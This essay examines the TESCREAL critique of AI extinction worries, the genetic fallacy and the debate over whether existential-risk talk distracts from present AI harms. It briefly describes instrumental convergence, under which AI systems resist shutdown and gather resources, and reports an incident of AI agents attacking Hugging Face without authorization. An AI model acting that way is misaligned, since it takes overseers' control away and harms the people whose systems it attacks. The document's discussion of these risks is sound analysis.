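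According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres see the push to build AGI as a continuation of the eugenicists' wish to create superior beings. They argue that it has led companies to build systems without a defined purpose, which nobody can test properly. An engineer can check a bridge against the loads it has to carry, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no comparable requirements to check. They also argue that these systems use enormous resources, and that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as guardians of safety while they harm people. They want researchers to build systems with well-defined tasks instead.

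Gebru and Torres's argument about testing doesn't depend on their history of eugenics. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they first argue that nobody can adequately test AGI for safety, then ask why so many people treat it as an unquestioned goal. They trace that goal to eugenics mainly to explain why people want AGI, and such an explanation can be correct whether or not AGI is dangerous.

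Some of the historical links are stronger than others. Huxley's role is well documented, but it is weak evidence about a programmer who became worried about AI last year. The messages from the 1990s are more relevant because some of the people on that mailing list, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, went on to shape the debate about AI. One of Bostrom's messages was racist, and he repudiated it in 2023.

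The link to eugenics is most disputed for effective altruism. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post defending the movement, traces its origins to the philosophers William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer and denies that any of them is a eugenicist. Torres points out that Singer's book *Should the Baby Live?* endorsed killing some disabled newborns, which many disability activists would consider a form of eugenics.

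### What the critics do not conclude

Torres's doubts about extinction concern how AI would kill everyone. In Truthdig, Torres goes through several proposals, including Bostrom's hidden factories that release nerve gas everywhere at once and Yudkowsky's artificial microbes that kill everybody at the same moment. Some defenders respond that a superintelligence's technology would look like magic to us. Torres answers that if anything is possible, nobody can say whether such a system would destroy humanity or spare it. This objection may be wrong, but it addresses the claim itself. Neither Gebru nor Torres argues that eugenicists' influence on the people who fear extinction shows that AI cannot kill everyone.

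They also accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. In the interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Sirius, 2023), Torres said that profit as well as ideology drives the race to build AGI. Torres also said that editing genes to prevent terrible diseases could be permissible in some circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with the view that any connection with eugenics makes an idea unacceptable.

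If Gebru and Torres are right about what drives the race to build AGI, their history is a reason for more alarm, because people who expect AGI to bring paradise may accept a larger chance of disaster to get it. Torres writes that if anything poses a direct and immediate threat to humanity, it is the bundle of ideologies behind the race.

Some people do make the cruder inference, however. Bristow and colleagues recorded the accusation that roots in eugenics undermine all research on catastrophic AI risk. The reply that an argument's origins don't determine whether it is sound is a good answer to that accusation.

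### Eugenics and the correlation coefficient

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false, or true. "Genetic" here refers to origin, not genes. *Against TESCREALISM* illustrates the mistake by pointing out that having a eugenicist for a great-great-grandfather does not make someone a eugenicist. It also asks whether readers should discard all the ideas of the political philosopher John Rawls because he supported a form of eugenics.

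Applied to AI, the origins reply has four steps:

1. Whether AI could kill everyone depends on what future systems can do, what they aim at, and whether people can stop them.
2. The beliefs of the people who first raised the alarm do not settle any of these questions.
3. The alarm could therefore be justified even if everyone who first raised it was a eugenicist.
4. A critic who wants to show that it is unjustified has to find fault with the arguments or the evidence.

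The history of modern statistics shows why this reasoning is sound, because three of the people who developed it were committed eugenicists. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, introduced the idea of correlation five years later. Karl Pearson, who gave the correlation coefficient its standard form, became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London. Ronald Fisher, who later held the same chair, developed many of the methods that scientists use to design and analyse experiments.

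The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y, and Σ means "add up over all cases". Suppose four similar fields receive 1, 2, 3 and 4 bags of fertilizer and yield 2, 1, 4 and 3 tonnes of grain. Both averages are 2.5. The top line comes to 3 and each sum under the square root comes to 5, so r = 3 ÷ √(5 × 5) = 0.6. Anyone who does the calculation gets the same answer, whatever they think of Pearson.

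But Pearson also used sound formulas in unsound research. In 1925 he and Margaret Moul published a statistical study of Jewish schoolchildren in London and used it to argue against Jewish immigration. Eugenics influenced which children they measured, what they measured, and what they thought the results justified. Someone could accept every calculation and still reject the study's conclusion about who should be allowed into Britain.

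The comparison with AI is imperfect because anyone can check a correlation in minutes, but nobody can yet check a prediction about superintelligence. When people cannot check a claim directly, they rely more on the judgment of those who make it, so it matters more how those people came to believe it.

### When a belief's origins are evidence

In philosophy, a debunking argument uses the causes of a belief to undermine it. Guy Kahane described the usual structure in 2011. The first premise is that a certain cause produced the belief. The second is that this cause does not track the truth, meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. In a well-known example, Sharon Street argued that natural selection gave people moral attitudes that helped them survive and reproduce, and that it would be a strange coincidence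 if those attitudes also matched moral facts independent of us.

Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that the belief is false. Suppose a town thinks there is a 10% chance that a factory is leaking poison, and an inspector raises the alarm. If she would do so 80% of the time when there is a leak and 20% of the time when there isn't, the chance of a leak rises to about 31%:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

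The town then learns that she sells gas masks and would have raised the alarm 80% of the time either way. Her warning no longer counts as evidence, so the chance goes back to 10%. It doesn't fall to zero, because her greed is no evidence that the factory is safe. Similarly, if the people who warn about AI were shown to be biased, everyone would still have to judge the risk by the remaining evidence.

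Who raised the alarm matters when a claim rests on someone's word. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction was a single sentence with no argument, so its force came from its signatories. Critics can fairly ask what those people know, what they stand to gain and how good their past judgments have been. The same questions apply to Ord's 1 in 6, which is his own estimate and not a measured frequency. Yudkowsky's record also matters to anyone who takes his forecasts on trust. According to Globaia, he once predicted that the singularity, the point at which self-improving AI surpasses humanity, would come in 2025.

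This objection is weaker against arguments that other people can examine. *Against TESCREALISM* appeals to instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, since both help with almost any goal. The post overstates the argument by claiming that nearly any goal would entail wiping out humanity. That would also require a system capable of wiping out humanity and people unable to prevent it. A reader can find this gap without knowing anything about the author's politics.

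Evidence about actual systems depends even less on who first worried about extinction. METR reached its findings about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 by investigating what the agents did. The incident supports the premise that AI systems can act in ways their makers did not authorize, though it does not show that such systems could kill everyone.

Funders can distort a field by choosing which hypotheses get studied, even if every researcher is honest. Suppose donors pay for 90 studies that look for ways AI could cause extinction and 10 that look for obstacles. If half the studies in each group find a good argument, the literature will contain 45 arguments for the danger and 5 against it. Someone who counted them would think the case for danger was nine times as strong, although both searches succeeded equally often.

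According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres say that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Much of that money went into building AI, so the figure doesn't measure spending on research into extinction. Companies that sell AI also have reasons to look for benefits rather than dangers, so funding can distort views of the risk in either direction.

Funding also doesn't explain well how the worry began. In her conversation with Torres, Gebru recalls that a decade earlier the people who held it were on the fringe and many AI researchers laughed at them. Money may have helped the idea spread, but some people held it before working on it was a well-funded career.

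Gebru calls the movement a secular religion, and other critics have developed the comparison. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organization, compares stories of AI upheaval followed by utopia with Judeo-Christian accounts of the apocalypse. If people believe in an AI apocalypse because they find such stories compelling, they might believe in it even if the danger were imaginary.

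The ideology cannot explain why its followers make opposite predictions about AGI. Torres divides them into "doomers", who think AGI will probably kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who think it probably won't and want to build it quickly. Both groups largely share a vision of digital people spreading through space. Torres says Yudkowsky moved from optimism about the singularity to fear of it in the early 2000s. The ideology better explains what the two groups have in common, including the conviction that AGI is coming and that nothing else matters as much.

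The debunking argument is also stronger against some reasons for prioritizing AI than against the worry itself. Gebru remembers hearing about a speech at an effective altruism conference more than ten years earlier, in which the investor Peter Thiel called AI the most important thing to work on. The person who told her about it justified this by the longtermist calculation that even a minuscule chance of extinction outweighs everything else. Anyone who reasons this way will give AI the same priority even if new evidence makes the danger a thousand times less likely.

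Torres compares this to an absurd warning that the universe will explode the next time someone sneezes, which by the same arithmetic would be a reason not to sneeze. People can avoid this objection if they think extinction is fairly likely and would change their minds if it turned out not to be.

### Did other people reach the same worry independently?

If people with no connection to the bundle had reached the same conclusion, the bundle's ideology would be a less likely explanation for the worry. In the factory example, a second report of a leak, from an inspector who investigates separately and is as reliable as the first was thought to be, would raise the chance of a leak from 31% to 64%. If the second inspector only repeats what the first told him, the chance stays at 31%.

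The mathematician Alan Turing is a good candidate for an independent source. In a lecture in about 1951, he suggested that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and that people should eventually expect them to take control. He mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, published in 1872, eleven years before Galton coined the word "eugenics". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, traces that movement's roots to eugenics and Russian Cosmism but dates the movement itself to the early 1990s, so Turing and Wiener can't have got the idea from it.

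However, neither of them predicted that AI would kill everyone. They are independent sources for the fear of losing control, but it takes further argument to get from losing control to extinction. In the interview with Sirius, Torres says that people were already discussing extinction in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly out of concern that everyone alive would die. The history of transhumanism is therefore more informative about Bostrom's later definition of existential risk, which emphasizes the lost future, than about the ordinary fear that everybody might die.

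Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, are harder to classify. Gebru says neither belonged to the bundle, but she recalls that Bengio became a "full-blown Doomer" after talking to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on existential risk. She also points out that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. Torres remembers people in the movement wondering years earlier how to convince Hinton and Bengio that superintelligence mattered.

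These connections make it doubtful that Hinton and Bengio came up with the worry on their own, but they don't show that either man accepted it on trust. Both understood neural networks better than most of the people trying to persuade them, and could check the arguments for themselves. Both have said that the rapid progress of language models changed their minds, which fits the timing, since they had known about the arguments for years without becoming alarmed. Their change of view is therefore some additional evidence, but less than two separate discoveries would be.

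### Replies to Gebru and Torres

One of the best-known replies comes from within transhumanism. James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They object that critics have lumped varied philosophies together as toxic and reactionary, and blamed a Silicon Valley elite for promoting them. They consider this conspiracy thinking, and want a left-wing futurism that corrects these philosophies rather than abandoning them. They also discuss alternatives to "bourgeois futurism", the podcast's term, in the Bungacast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

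Hughes, a democratic socialist, is evidence that transhumanists need not share the politics of technology billionaires. Torres accepts this but considers Hughes's influence minor compared with Bostrom's. The accusation of conspiracy thinking seems too strong. Most of the acronym's labels fit Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and the movements' overlapping institutions, conferences and donors are publicly documented. Gebru and Torres can describe those links without claiming that anyone plotted in secret.

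In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan criticizes Torres more narrowly, for often treating people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. Brennan's example is an effective altruist who finds the arguments about advanced AI convincing but has no interest in transhumanism. Torres has since said that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animal welfare are not part of the movement, which helps but doesn't cover this example.

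Other replies apply the critics' method to the critics. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on an effective altruism forum, traces Gebru and Torres's rhetoric to theological and ideological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. If a position's origins could refute it, these origins would count against theirs as well. Scholars regularly separate ideas from the people who had them. For example, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter critical of Bostrom, uses Martin Heidegger's account of human care while acknowledging his fascism and antisemitism.

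Part of the moral objection does not depend on any connection with eugenics. A commenter in an online discussion of Hughes and Sennesh's essay thought that Gebru and Torres sometimes said false or misleading things about effective altruists, but conceded that there was a genuine problem. A theory that holds that creating happy people is good and that no prohibition is absolute could in principle justify killing people to replace them with happier ones. The commenter thought it unsurprising that this reminds people of historical genocides.

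### The questions that never got asked

The critics' best reply is that an idea's origins influence which questions people ask and who benefits from the answers. Torres complains that the literature on humanity's future almost never considers what Muslims, feminists, disabled people or Afrofuturists might want that future to be. Gebru adds that many peoples have long traditions of caring for future generations and for nature, so concern for the future did not have to start with Western philosophy. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), including Margaret Mitchell, similarly argue that the widespread emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to justify the goals they choose.

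The score that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested shows how this could happen inside an organization. Globaia's digest reports that the score assigned low value to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest value to people working on AI. It also took points away from a candidate with an average IQ. An organization that hired by such a score would gradually fill with people who already agreed that AI came first. Their agreement would look like a considered judgment, although the score had helped to produce it. Hiring this way would produce agreement whether or not AI is dangerous, though a single trial doesn't show how widely anyone used the score.

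Few people have replied that an AI catastrophe would hit the poor hardest, which may be another sign of a narrow agenda, though it doesn't prove that eugenics was responsible. Philosophers of any background who define the problem as the loss of everyone, or of the entire future, have little reason to study differences among the victims. But people from countries with weak hospitals and frequent wars might well have asked about those differences sooner.

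Gebru thinks the ideology also suits the rich, because under it a billionaire's duty is to save humanity with his money and intellect, not to give up his wealth or treat his workers better. Her example is Elon Musk, who she says can regard racial discrimination in his factory as a small concern compared with the fate of the species. There can also be a more direct commercial motive for building AGI, which doesn't require believing in posthumans. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

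Neither who invented a belief nor who benefits from it is a good guide to whether it is true. Smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The origins reply therefore defeats the inference that AI cannot cause extinction because the wrong people said it would. It doesn't answer a complaint about whose questions get studied, because that complaint doesn't depend on the alarm being false. Pearson's formula was correct, but the Jewish families whose children he measured still had good reason to object to how he used it.

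## Does alarm about catastrophe take attention and money from present harms?

Complaints about which questions researchers study have more force when time and money are scarce, because work on one problem then leaves less for others. The distraction hypothesis is that attention to AI catastrophe leaves less time and money for addressing present harms. Both critics and defenders have usually been more confident than their data justify.

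### How distraction would work

In 2023, four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, proposed a way that alarm about catastrophe could take attention and money from present harms. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, starts from the limits of people and institutions. A government can pass only so many laws a year, a researcher can study only so many dangers, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same danger.

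Richards and colleagues conclude that making extinction a global priority would necessarily divert attention and resources from problems such as AI's effects on workers, privacy and biased decisions. They compare the risk from AI with that of an asteroid strike, which could also threaten humanity's existence. Governments spend little on preventing a strike because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

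They don't want all research on extinction to stop, and they accept that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to AI safety in general. That concession weakens their conclusion, because although attention is finite, attention to extinction need not displace attention to present harms. Someone reading about extinction might otherwise have read about biased hiring software, or about something unrelated to AI, such as football.

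Whether alarm about catastrophe takes attention from present harms depends on how much attention those harms would have received without it. Suppose a newspaper runs 10 stories about AI a month, 8 on present harms and 2 on catastrophe. After a wave of alarm it runs 30, with 18 on present harms and 12 on catastrophe. A critic could complain that the share of stories on present harms has fallen from 80% to 60%, and a defender could reply that their number has more than doubled, but neither figure shows the alarm's effect. If the paper would have run 12 stories on present harms without the alarm, the alarm added 6, but if it would have run 25 because AI was spreading anyway, the alarm reduced the number by 7.

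The answer could also differ between readers, editors, donors and governments. A reader can start worrying about extinction without worrying any less about surveillance, but a government can't spend the same money on both problems.

### What headlines do to people's worries

The best evidence is about individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The two political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

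In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, they rated whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up an outcome's likelihood with its importance, so in Study 2, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3, with 4,800 Americans in June, included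 all three questions.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms. A negative number would indicate distraction.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | P | Adjusted P |
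|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, 1–5 scale | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | 2 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and 0.00 means less than 0.005. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. But the two researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, so about three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance alone (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The adjusted P corrects for this. After the correction, the only clear effect in the table is the first one, that reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing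 present harms.

The impact result in Study 2 is the one critics could cite. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P of 0.051 just misses the significance threshold. The result is also plausible, since biased hiring software may well look less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

Study 3 did not reproduce the effect found in Study 2. Its estimate was +0.11, and the reported P value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out an effect as large as Study 2's but not a small one. Study 3's estimate deserves more weight because it had more participants, and each rated every statement about present harms instead of one chosen at random. However, all of its participants were American, while half of Study 2's were British, so it can't exclude an effect confined to Britain.

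Every group in Study 3 rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated the two as having about the same impact if they happened. This is odd, because existential harms include the end of humanity. Many participants may have used the scale to express general concern rather than to compare the two outcomes.

The experiments also made it easy for people to worry about both. Participants could give every danger a 10, whereas editors and parliaments have limited space and time and have to choose. The first two studies also asked people to rank dangers, which would test a trade-off more closely, but the published article assesses distraction only by the separate ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting may also not have the same effect as seeing them for three years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats the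 question as unsettled, since the experiments don't show what happens to funding, regulation and the public agenda.

A much smaller survey did ask about policy and money. A student on an AI safety course asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias, in varying order. Those asked about safety first were no less concerned about bias and no less willing to fund research on it, and they were more supportive of policies against it. Because the sample is so small, this is only weak evidence.

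Extinction may also have taken up less public attention than critics feared. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most effective themes. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement on extinction, and searches for "AI regulation" rose markedly only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. These findings are more credible because they were unwelcome to Trippenbach and colleagues, who want strong rules against catastrophic risks.

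### Searches, followers and news coverage

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher whose own work was closer to catastrophic risk made the first serious attempt to measure distraction outside the laboratory. The researcher examined new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and drew a comparison with environmentalism. The analysis is now dated, but it still matters because *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on it for much of its evidence.

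For the searches, the researcher assumed that general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and each present harm. He therefore adjusted for general interest when testing whether more searches about existential risk went with more or fewer searches about present harms and the people who work on them. The first column of figures below gives his estimates of that effect, with 95% ranges. The second shows how interest changed between the months after ChatGPT's release and the months after the alarm of spring 2023. Both are in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for each topic usually vary.

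| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | Change after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to +0.39) | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to +0.30) | −0.5 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 (−0.04 to +0.37) | +0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (+0.06 to +0.49) | +0.3 |

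The researcher acknowledged that alarm about catastrophe may have distracted from copyright. The estimate for AI ethics is also negative, though small. Interest in both topics still rose a great deal over the period, but it may have risen less than it otherwise would have.

These estimates depend on the doubtful assumption that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. A parliamentary hearing at which witnesses discussed both extinction and bias would raise searches for both, and this would wrongly appear in the model as interest in one causing interest in the other. The researcher conceded that the model was not accurate and that the evidence was weak.

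Critics of the alarm also gained Twitter followers faster during and after it, with sudden jumps for Whittaker and Bender, among others. But some of the new followers may have come for the debate about extinction, which they could follow without learning about present harms such as wrongful arrests.

Some observers think AI researchers themselves are the most distracted. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* describes a report by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. Reisner heard Bengio warn that people might use powerful AI to sway public opinion, but Bengio didn't mention that fake videos already do. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote there about whether researchers were having the wrong nightmares. When an audience member objected that everyone already knew about harms such as chatbot addiction,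 she answered that she kept hearing people discuss mass unemployment and human extinction instead.

Tufekci's experience matters, but it comes from one conference. Reisner also wrote that many AI developers were thinking about tangible problems while imagined ones dominated the public conversation. If so, the distraction was more in the news and on conference stages than in laboratories.

Attention to one present harm can also take attention from another. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that leading corporate initiatives and the technical literature have covered other AI risks at the expense of lost skills, addiction and damage to mental health. The better-covered risks it lists include discrimination and misinformation as well as loss of control. Someone who wanted more research on chatbot addiction could therefore complain about the attention given to biased software as well as to extinction.

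The charge of distraction came back in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. Ball (2026) added in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Jacobin answered the alarm with *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), a long article on the damage AI was doing in war, health care and education.

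The Jacobin article is an example of alarm about catastrophe leading to coverage of present harms, since the news gave an editor a reason to commission a response. But we can't tell from three opinion pieces what happened to coverage as a whole. Nobody seems to have published a count of stories about present harms before and after that September. A useful count would include reporting on particular cases, such as a wrongful arrest or a benefit system that cut people off, and exclude articles that mention present harms only to complain about distraction.

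### Where the money came from

Grants are a better test than headlines, because money spent on one project can't be spent on another. The researcher who analysed the search data also looked at two American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, that fund much of the work on present harms. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the alarm, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000.

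That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a slow decline, because foundations can take months to approve a grant and had probably begun considering some of these grants before the alarm.

A fair comparison of total funding for the two fields is hard to make, and nobody seems to have published one. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024. The ten philanthropies gave no timetable for their $200 million. If they spread it over five years, it would come to $40 million a year, less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2024.

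A large difference in funding between the fields would show that donors value them differently, which critics can reasonably object to, but not that one field took money from the other. Ford and MacArthur were never the main funders of research on extinction. If Coefficient Giving had spent less on AI catastrophe, the money might well have gone to its work on malaria or farm animals rather than to the Algorithmic Justice League. The people most likely to lose out from its spending on AI catastrophe may therefore be poor people whom AI has never affected.

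Concern about catastrophe could draw researchers away from work on present harms even if no foundation cut its funding for that work. A student who could work on either biased software or rogue AI may choose the field with more scholarships and better-paid jobs, and a count of grants would not show that choice.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction charge as a formal argument, pieced together from newspapers, blogs and interviews:

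1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI; it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves; it lets AI companies turn public discussion towards the future; and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

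They mainly dispute the first premise. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, as executives are in many industries. Tobacco and energy executives, though, usually played down the dangers of their products.

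As for politicians, Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more distant dangers.

They also dispute the second premise, because attention is not always fixed and a danger as large as extinction can lead people to consider many other risks. But they concede that the four effects could produce *some* distraction, in practice as well as in principle. Companies could distract the public by speaking only of systems that don't exist yet and playing down what current ones do. The two kinds of risk may also call for different measures. For example, cleaning biased data does nothing to prevent a takeover. They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported", which is weaker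 than saying it is false.

This is a careful reply to the argument as they state it, but a critic could state the argument better. The first premise lists four effects, though one alone could be enough to cause distraction. The argument also leaves out the mechanism that Richards and colleagues proposed, which is that attention is finite. Alarm about catastrophe could crowd out present harms even if no executive ever spoke to a politician, because a committee that spends time on one has less time for the other.

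Some of the evidence is also out of date. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, so it no longer shows that American policy makes room for both concerns. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. His affiliation is no reason to reject the paper's arguments, but its judgments about what counts as "some" distraction deserve extra scrutiny.

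### Two summits

The AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics than anything in the search data. Three of its four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality.

The organizers explained that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues defend this by comparing it to environmental diplomacy, in which governments hold summits on climate change and leave habitat loss and air pollution to others. The comparison works for a British council's faulty software, which Britain can fix alone, but less well for many of the harms that decolonial critics care about, such as exploited labour, exported surveillance tools and mining for computer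 parts. These harms cross borders, and the countries where people suffer them often have little power over the companies responsible.

The emphasis on catastrophe did not last. At the next summit that drew wide attention, in Paris in February 2025, the host's declaration called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable. According to Fortune (2025), Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that he had not come to talk about AI safety but about "AI opportunity". The United States refused to sign the declaration, and many observers attributed the refusal to the text's references to inclusion and digital divides. Britain also refused, citing national security and concerns about global governance. In Paris, economic growth and national security were the main topics competing with present harms for attention, and hardly anyone was talking about extinction.

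### How Britain's safety institute dropped bias

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain changed the name and remit of its AI Safety Institute, giving the critics their best single example. The institute, created in 2023 in response to the rapid progress of AI, tests advanced models before and after companies release them.

The UK's AI Safety Institute originally had a broad remit. The government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme possibility of losing control of AI completely. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed AI's effects on society, including biased outputs, invasions of privacy and systemic discrimination, as one of four priorities for testing. The other three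 were dangerous uses such as making weapons, the security of the models themselves, and loss of control.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change.

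Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which named both as things to test for. But testing for bias may never have been a large part of the staff's work. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start.

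In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) also said that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the scheme provided a little over £465,000 for four projects. It ended in March 2025, the month after his letter.

The AI Security Institute's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million, and DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million in each of the following four years. The Fairness Innovation Challenge's entire budget would pay for about two and a half days of the institute's work. The two budgets are an imperfect measure of British spending on fairness and catastrophe, since regulators and universities also work on bias and the institute also works on crimes that hurt people now. But Kyle chose the challenge as his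 main example of where bias would get attention.

People who work on present harms objected at once. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with these harms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that the agency might investigate the dangers of using AI in defence, but feared that superficial checks in the name of security would clear systems for military use before they were ready.

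### Alarm or security politics?

The outcome in Britain fits the distraction hypothesis, since the institute kept the catastrophic risks and dropped bias, but the timing fits less well. If alarm about catastrophe had pushed bias out, it should have done so in 2023, when the alarm was fresh and ministers were deciding what the institute was for. Instead, they included bias in its remit. It stayed there for 15 months, until the week Britain sided with the United States in Paris.

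Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, attributes the change to Britain's wish to align with new American priorities. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) gave the same explanation at the time. This is an inference from the timing and from what ministers said, since their private reasons are not public.

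Events in the United States support this view, because the Trump administration turned against work on catastrophe and work on fairness together. Vance said in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Within days, Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the American AI Safety Institute in its mass firings of new federal employees. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that officials also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" together from a list of skills the government expected of scientists who worked with the institute.

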